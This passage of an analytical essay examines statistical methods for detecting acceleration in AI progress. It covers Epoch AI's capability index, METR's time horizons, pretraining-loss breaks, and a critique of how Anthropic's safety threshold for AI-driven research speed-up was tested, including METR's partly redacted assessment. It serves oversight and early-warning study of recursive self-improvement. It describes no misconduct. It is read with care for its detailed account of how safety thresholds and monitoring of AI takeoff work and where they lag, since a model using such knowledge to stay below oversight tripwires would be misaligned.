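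Suppose two tests each have a sharpness of 1, and one model scores 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. Its capability is one unit above the first test's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the tests are two units apart. A second model took only the easier test and scored 88%, so its capability is two units above that test's difficulty. A third took only the harder test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The second and third models are therefore equally capable, even though they took different tests.

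Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 tests at once, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and sharpnesses that predict scores closest to the 1,324 real ones. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its sharpness to 1. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume steady progress.

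When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with some tests removed at random, the best models' yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, close to the main estimate of 0.55. But a single number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding test and worse on a test that uses images.

### Accelerations in simulated data

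Ho and colleagues then checked whether their method could detect a known acceleration in simulated data. In their example, 600 models come out at random dates over ten years. The models' capabilities follow a straight line that becomes steeper in 2027, with random noise, while the tests get harder at a constant pace. Each model takes a quarter of the tests, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

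The method calculates the index from only the remaining scores, keeps the models at the frontier, and fits two connected lines whose breakpoint is not set in advance. If the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, the method reports an acceleration.

The test detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was ordinary and all models accelerated. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

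The high false alarm rate explains much of the rule's speed. The slope formula gives a delay of 3.5 months at a 5% false alarm rate, but 2.1 months at 38%. An alarm from such a rule is weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the rule caught every real acceleration, an alarm would raise a 10% probability of a doubling to only 23%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

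### Why larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect

In these simulations, noise lengthened the delay about as much as the formula predicts. The size of the acceleration made only a small difference to the delay, whereas by the formula an observer should detect a fourfold acceleration in about half the time needed to detect a doubling, and an eightfold one in just over a quarter of the time.

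The threshold could explain this. Ho and colleagues used a threshold of 2 for real data, but they don't give the thresholds for their simulations of larger accelerations. If they raised the threshold to 4 for a fourfold acceleration and to 8 for an eightfold one, the estimated ratio would fall below the threshold about half the time in every case, so larger accelerations would be no easier to detect.

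False alarms could also hide the effect of the acceleration's size, because a fixed ratio doesn't account for uncertainty. Suppose that six models a year set records, the noise is 0.05 units and the growth rate hasn't changed. Three months after a supposed break, the new slope has a standard error of 0.28, so it appears to have doubled about 3% of the time. After six weeks, this happens 25% of the time, and searching for the breakpoint makes it more likely. Some early alarms in the simulations must therefore have occurred by chance, which doesn't depend on the size of the acceleration.

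Finally, the method can't estimate a new slope until a few models have come out after the break, which puts a lower limit on the detection delay. The one-month delay the formula predicts for an eightfold acceleration may be below that limit.

The agreement on noise is inconclusive. If a rule waits until its slope estimate reaches a certain precision, its delay grows with noise exactly as the formula predicts, whatever the size of the acceleration. Both results would fit such a rule.

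The paper's appendix doesn't resolve the question, because its settings differ from those in the main text. It lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times instead of 2, 4 and 8, and its narrow scenario has 10% of models accelerating instead of 25%. Its sample values give an initial pace of 0.35 units a year, although the text gives 0.55. The main text refers to a detailed analysis of false alarms in the appendix, but there isn't one. The figure of two to three months is therefore a rough guide.

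### The acceleration of 2024

In real data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below their threshold of 2, so the change would not have counted as an acceleration under their rule. Including earlier data lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the breakpoint to mid-2024.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the rescaled index and 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. The kinked line fit better than a straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI refitted the lines to many random resamples of the data. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date was March 2023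 to August 2024.

The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the interval for the break had ended. The method may have caused this mismatch in dates. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster pace, two connected lines could fit the jump only by bending upwards before it happened.

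### When could anyone have declared it?

Epoch AI published the score and release date of every model, so one can repeat the test using only the models released by a given date. The table shows the results of testing for a change of slope on 8 April 2024. With so few models, the threshold on F for a 5% false alarm rate is between about 5 and 8. The last two columns leave out the three oldest models, so their data start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

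| Latest record-setter | Slope ratio, from December 2021 | F | Slope ratio, from March 2022 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 32 |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 44 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 61 |

With the shorter record, an observer could have declared an acceleration in September 2024, five months after the break, and with much more confidence in December. With the full record, F only just passes its critical value in April 2025, a year after the break. Even this assumes the observer had chosen April 2024 as the break date in advance. Someone who had to search for the date would need an F of roughly 9 or 10, and would have had to wait until the second half of 2025. Someone searching in December 2024 would have identified a slowdown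 in early 2022 instead, because the record had jumped by almost 15 points in the three months before GPT-3.5.

The slope ratio was a poor guide. With the full record and a threshold of 2, it would have raised an alarm in September 2024, when there was almost no evidence of a change. It would then have cancelled the alarm in October 2025, when the evidence was much stronger.

These dates are also optimistic, because the scores were calculated in late 2025. An observer in 2024 would have had fewer test results for each model, and the index didn't exist yet. METR's researchers suggested in March 2025 that progress on their own measure had sped up during 2024, and that may be close to the earliest anyone could have made a well-supported public claim of acceleration.

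The real delay was therefore probably between five months and a year and a half, longer than the three or four months the formula gives. The formula assumes that the old trend is known precisely, but it was estimated from very few models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, while no other model has led for much longer than three months. Between GPT-4 and the breakpoint, only Claude 3 Opus set a new record, by less than one point.

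With so few models, the starting date can change the result substantially. Dropping the three oldest models raises the final slope ratio from 1.9 to 3.6. Dropping all models from before 2023 instead lowers it to 1.5, because the record then begins with LLaMA-65B, which GPT-4 beat by 17 points less than three weeks later. Progress was faster after April 2024 in all three cases, but the data don't show whether it was twice as fast.

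### One company's acceleration or everyone's?

The record combines the work of several companies, which didn't all speed up together. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration that year came only from OpenAI. OpenAI's models then held most of the records, so the industry's trend followed OpenAI's.

Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's best score rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (May 2024), then by 15 points a year up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Anthropic's rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), then by about 13 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

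According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows this change. Some people attribute it to coding agents that help build the next model, which would be an early sign of takeoff. nostalgebraist suggests the cause may instead be that Anthropic started large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If one company's pace doubles and then another's does, the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast.

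When a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving one, the record bends upwards even if neither company has changed its pace. This is a serious problem for any test that uses only the record. Fitting a separate trend to each company would avoid it, but each trend would rest on even fewer models.

### Eight curves on four measures

The tests described so far compare a straight line with a kinked one. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line with a possible kink, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that bend upwards smoothly, including an exponential and a hyperbola. It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

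To judge the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to some date and used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure was the average prediction error over the next six months. Prediction error is a better standard than fit to past data, because a flexible curve can follow old data closely and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main releases from three leading companies. It also held with daily values, which keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

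However, nobody could have used the winning curve in mid-2024, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a line to. Epoch AI included it with hindsight. Several of the smoothly bending curves also predicted well, so the comparison is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it will keep speeding up. Much of the record is compatible with both a single faster line and a hyperbola, which imply very different rates of future progress.

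The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work developers trained for, although the benchmark's record is short.

### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR's time horizon provides a longer check. Ho and colleagues note that METR's researchers saw the horizon's doubling time fall from seven months to four in 2024, a slope ratio of 1.75 on a log scale. Epoch AI fitted its own kinked line to METR's data and found a smaller acceleration, 40%, with a break in October 2024.

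The trend has since continued at close to the faster pace. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best public models reached 27 hours, compared with just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A fall in the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 makes the slope only 11% steeper, too little to count as a second acceleration.

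A small change like that could also come from the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and treats the estimate as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times. A systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

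The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task difficulty would change the slope. This could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, since they would finish sooner and make those tasks seem shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

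### A sharper break in pretraining loss

The largest recent acceleration appears in *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, which doesn't rely on tests. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69, and at 60% it is 0.51.

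In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published these figures for the company's models, hoping developers would use them to set shared safety standards. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

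A ratio of seven is far outside the range of uncertainty about the 2024 break, but it depends on an unusually slow baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5. Counting only record-setting models, as the ECI analyses do, would therefore move part of the improvement from 2026 back to early 2025.

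Mowshowitz also says the figures may not correct for a change that GPT-4o brought in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and later models would look worse than they are. That could have hidden progress before 2026 and exaggerated the break. The text used for the measurement also came from OpenAI's own code, and the company acknowledges that there was little of it. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and a measurement change in 2024 would not explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

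*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this view, the steep fall is mostly catching up, and the pace should drop once the backlog is gone. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, log-perplexity fell by roughly 0.045 a year, which is about twice the old pace rather than seven times.

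gw's explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration. The next few models should help to decide between them, because a backlog can be used up only once.

Progress also sped up at different times in the ECI and the loss data. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their ECI scores rose from 126 to 152. One reason is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems (Kaplan, Anthropic, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A test on loss would therefore have missed most of the acceleration of 2024.

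In 2026 the disagreement went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and METR's own capability index show no break to match the one in loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text better doesn't always gain as much from working at length on a problem. An observer would need to monitor both kinds of data and allow for the higher chance of a false alarm from watching more series.

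### Saturated tests and narrow subjects

A capability index also becomes less precise when the best models approach full marks. On a test with a sharpness of 1, an increase from 50% to 52% means a gain of 0.08 units of capability, but an increase from 95% to 97% means a gain of 0.53. A few lucky answers near the top can therefore look like a large gain in capability. Errors in a test's answer key instead make progress seem to stall, because they keep even a perfect model below 100%.

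New and harder tests solve this problem, but their difficulty is hard to estimate when most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. As better models add more scores, the estimated difficulty may fall, which would also change the models' estimated capabilities. The index is therefore subject to revision, as GDP figures are.

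Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared tests on which leading developers had published results with tests on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the whole difference were real and had built up since April 2024, removing it would lower the slope ratio from 1.95 to about 1.7. So training for the tests can't easily explain the acceleration, though it may have exaggerated it.

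Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share the same distortions. Changes of tests could have put similar kinks in the ECI and the time horizon, and the measures also cover similar subjects. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and developers have concentrated on them.

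The acceleration of 2024 was probably real, but it may have been much smaller in work that is hard to check, such as managing people or judging which research question to pursue. Faster progress in programming could still matter for takeoff, because AI development requires a great deal of programming. To find out whether AI is improving faster at most human work, an observer would need tests of the hard-to-check work, with several years of results from before the suspected acceleration.

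## Testing an AI company's acceleration threshold

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used a slope test on the AECI, its own version of the ECI, to help judge whether its models have crossed one of its safety thresholds. The test has had most of the problems described so far, including short records, revised scores and a suspected break at the end of the series. It also has a new one, because the threshold depends on why progress has sped up.

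### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they cause "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the acceleration test in the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

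The words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the data to confirm a doubling and doesn't need proof of the cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains why the cause of faster progress matters. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch early a dangerous feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A threshold based only on the pace of progress would also be triggered if the company hired more people or bought more chips.

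Anterola and colleagues compared Anthropic's threshold with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would lead to different conclusions from the same data. OpenAI's threshold requires five times the pace of 2024, so a doubling would fall far short. By the slope formula, a fivefold increase is detectable in about 1.4 months, compared with 3.5 months for a doubling, but OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last for several months. Four months at five times the old pace bring 20 months of ordinary progress, compared with eight at double the pace. Google DeepMind's threshold includes no figure, so nobody can calculate a detection delay or a false alarm rate for it.

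Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI can't be speeding them up. This inference works only if the test has enough power to detect a doubling and progress from other sources isn't slowing. Suppose that progress without AI would have fallen to 70% of its old pace, and AI brings it back to 100%. The slope ratio is then 1, although AI has made progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been. Anthropic wouldn't have crossed the threshold, which uses the old pace as its baseline, but the feedback loop would already have begun.

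### A single high score

Anthropic calculates the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, it fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of its own record-setting models, each at its best setting. In April it tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

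One high score can produce a spread like this. Suppose that the latest score lies d points above the old line, that the old line rises s points a year, and that the second line runs from a breakpoint T years earlier straight to the latest score. Then

slope ratio = 1 + d / (s × T).

Suppose the old line rises 15 points a year, about what METR's later estimates imply for the AECI, and the new model scores five points above it. The ratio of the new slope to the old is then 1.7 if the breakpoint is six months before the new model, 2.0 if it is four months before, and 3.0 if it is two. The same score could produce both Anthropic's lowest and highest ratios if the earliest breakpoint were almost four times as far back as the latest.

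The score was also uncertain. A 95% interval for Anthropic's recent models is about ten points wide, or a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that much noise and a 5% false alarm rate, a single model must score at least 4.1 points above the old trend line to raise an alarm. If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a model would have to come out five months after the change to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less precise.

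Anthropic checked whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. It recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This is the right check for a suspected break at the end of a series, but the system card doesn't report a false alarm rate from it. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards but that it didn't know whether the bend would last, which was a fair reading of one new point.

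### Why Anthropic said the threshold was not met

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic interviewed the staff involved, who said they had made the key advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because the company keeps the details secret.

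The measurement lags behind a model's effect on research. A higher score for Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, which earlier models assisted with. Its own contribution would show only in its successors' scores. The company can make this argument at every release, because by the time a slope shows that a model has sped up research, the company has newer models and can say that the evidence concerns an older one. This delay is a reason to suspect that the threshold may be crossed before the data show it.

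Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this less than doubled the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It also argued that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the observed productivity gain, or about a 40-fold gain. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

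Cotra's assumptions lead to a much lower requirement. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine times. A fourfold uplift reported by staff would then already be at the lower end of that range.

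The two estimates differ by a factor of four to ten, and published data don't show which is more accurate. The reports of uplift are also unreliable. After testing a later model, METR told Anthropic that it suspected the fourfold figure was too high. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

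Output data avoid some of these problems. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In every model Kwa tried, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

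*Early claims of AI breakthroughs were overstated.* In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or that the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

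Together these reasons make it unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by early 2026. Only the second and third help much in predicting what would happen next, and both depend on the newest models' effect on research, which Anthropic couldn't yet measure.

### A jump or a faster pace?

The next models seemed to support the view that Mythos Preview was an exception. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both scored on the old trend line, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. However, Opus is a smaller class of model than Mythos. Neither model set a record, so they didn't enter the slope ratio.

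Three further models then scored above the old line. Anthropic published new figures for two of them in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, after adding models and benchmarks to the index:

| Model | Score in July 2026 (95% interval) | Score in September 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
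| Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

The revisions were as large as the differences between the models. Someone who compared the September figure for Mythos 5.1 with the July figure for Opus 5 would have concluded that progress had stopped. In July, Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it didn't count the model as part of the frontier. This was reasonable because the intervals overlapped almost completely, but it departed from the April rule of including every record.

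In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a "one-time event", a level shift that lifted the whole trend line, after which progress resumed at its old pace. The system cards for the last two models in the table came out 39 days apart. The old pace would add 1.6 points in that time, and double the pace would add about 3.2. The actual gain was 1.3 points, much closer to the old pace, but this is weak evidence because the two predictions differ by less than the error in either score.

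Allowing for a level shift lengthens the wait because the observer must estimate the new slope from models released after the jump, instead of measuring how far they rise above the old line. With regular releases, this multiplies the delay by about 1.6, whatever the noise. If seven models a year set records, detecting a doubling takes about five months when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.15 points, as in Epoch AI's public scores, and eight months when it is 2.5 points. The September conclusion came less than five months after Mythos Preview, so it was premature unless the noise was at the low end of this range.

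Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. These didn't show a sustained doubling due to AI, but Anthropic admitted that they lag and that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. Its other evidence was about whether AI could replace its staff. In one test, CoBench, a model gets Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a full substitute for its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. This result is useful evidence on the first way to cross the threshold, but AI could double the pace of research long before it can replace every researcher.

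### METR's assessment

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

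METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this conclusion as the judgement of most of the staff involved.

The published evidence comes mainly from the AECI:

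| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the old pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The choice of method matters at least as much as chance. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an error in the index. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

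METR's data included unreleased models, which make a pure level shift harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still claim that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models also raised the estimated slope ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. An outside observer applying the same test to public models would therefore have found weaker evidence of acceleration.

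A jump and a faster pace could both have occurred. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope. This fits the scores quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the old one. The ratio is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model. Without a jump, the recent trend rises by about 29 points a year. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has doubled only recently, but warns that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expect.

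These refits deserve some weight because a jump explains why Mythos Preview scored so far above Opus 4.7. But dprkay tried many versions of the graph on few models, and the error bars are large enough that several versions fit. More models from the same family would help separate the two effects.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A series of scores can't show why its slope changed. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

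The 80% figure can affect whether the threshold is met. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI alone to double the pace at that share. Whether the threshold requires this depends on how one reads the policy. In April, Anthropic described its concern as the model's own contribution, which suggests counting only AI's share. The July wording, as Cotra summarises it, requires a doubling plausibly attributable to AI, which could allow small contributions from other causes.

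If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because it trained reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did, it would be a coincidence that the speed-up came while Anthropic was using AI research assistants. In support, nostalgebraist notes that coding agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

METR partly allows for this, because it accepts that other factors may have started the acceleration before AI became the main cause. But if the AECI has followed a single straight line since October 2025, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since the gains from a new training method may run out, but it needs evidence. dprkay's version, in which the pace was 1.5 times the old one at first and doubled later, would fit METR's account more naturally.

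Staff at Anthropic don't all agree on the cause either. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring, and one of those two considers it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic removed the details.

Anthropic's redactions are the main obstacle to judging METR's conclusion. METR says it could share its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can roughly check the slope, but they have to trust METR about its cause.

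There is some reason to trust METR's conclusion, because its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, published in September, had led it to suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to speed up AI research drastically. The staff who went into Anthropic therefore had to change their minds, which makes it less likely that they read what they hoped to find into ambiguous evidence.

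### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic has moved closer to saying that it has crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

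METR's criticism seems right, because the uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, shortly before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) adds that the company said its current models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because the pace of progress has about doubled and AI is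 probably the main reason. Anthropic staff also say informally that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra estimates that keeping up a doubled pace takes a very roughly tenfold uplift, because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. But if the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April estimate still holds, a 12-fold uplift would make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

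Whether the test raises an alarm depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Treating METR's interval for the slope ratio as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled. That is too low to trigger a rule requiring 95% confidence in a doubling, but high enough to have already triggered one requiring Anthropic to rule out a doubling with the same confidence. Anthropic introduced the slope to rule out acceleration, and by the second rule it can no longer do so.

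The July wording also favours caution, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. A company that says it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting it, although "may" leaves room for doubt. The evidence for a sustained doubling caused by AI alone is still weaker than Cotra suggests, given the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included and the possibility of a jump. But an early warning threshold is meant to apply before the evidence is conclusive.

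METR dates the faster pace to October 2025 but published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months later. Anthropic's index showed a bend after about six months, but the company attributed it first to human research and then to a one-time jump. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, each speed-up helps produce the next, and superintelligence arrives within a year. If that were right, another 13-month delay would be too long.

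## Comparing the definitions by delay and false alarms

A definition that gives years of warning before a gradual acceleration may be useless for a sudden one. The fairest comparison is to test every definition on the same two scenarios, one smooth and one abrupt. The figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### A smooth acceleration

Suppose world output follows the hyperbola Y = A / (T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Its growth rate is 1 / (T − t), so if growth starts at 3% a year, T is about 33.3 years away. With τ years left, the next doubling takes τ/2 years, because output doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The four-year doubling in Christiano's rule therefore begins with eight years left and ends with four left, in year 29.3. In this example, a test should warn of the first one-year doubling, which begins with two years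 left, in year 31.3.

The four-year doubling gives about nine months' warning in practice, compared with two years in theory. Annual figures don't show the doubling until year 30, and the World Bank's figures can take another seven months to appear.

A test of average growth does much better. Let the observer know when the acceleration may have begun, and add up all growth above 3% a year since then. After n years, the expected total is

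−ln(1 − n/T) − n/T,

while independent noise gives it a standard deviation of σ√n. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the total must again reach 2.49 standard deviations. With σ at 1.5 points, this happens after about 15 years, when the expected total is 14.8 points and the test needs 14.4. Growth is then about 5.4% a year, and the four-year doubling is still 14 years from completion.

Noise delays the detection of accelerating growth less than it delays the detection of a one-time jump, because the signal keeps getting stronger. Doubling the noise extends the delay from 15 years to 20, whereas it would quadruple the delay for a jump. If 30% of each year's deviation carries over to the next year, the delay is 17 years.

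CUSUM doesn't require the starting date. If it is set to detect a one-point rise with one false alarm a century, its total starts to climb in year 5 and passes the threshold in year 15 when the data have no noise. Noise would usually make the alarm come slightly earlier, because the total can't fall below zero.

However, an alarm in year 15 shows only that growth has risen, and 5.4% could be a new steady rate. Even an observer who knew that rate exactly would need about seven more years to show that growth was still rising, and one who had to estimate it would need longer. A second alarm would therefore come in year 22 at the earliest, nine years before the one-year doubling begins.

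The result for AI capability depends on how closely capability is tied to output. If the pace of a capability index rises in proportion to output growth, that pace doubles in year 17. The average pace since year 0 does not reach twice the old pace until year 27, so using that average delays detection by ten years, even with perfect data.

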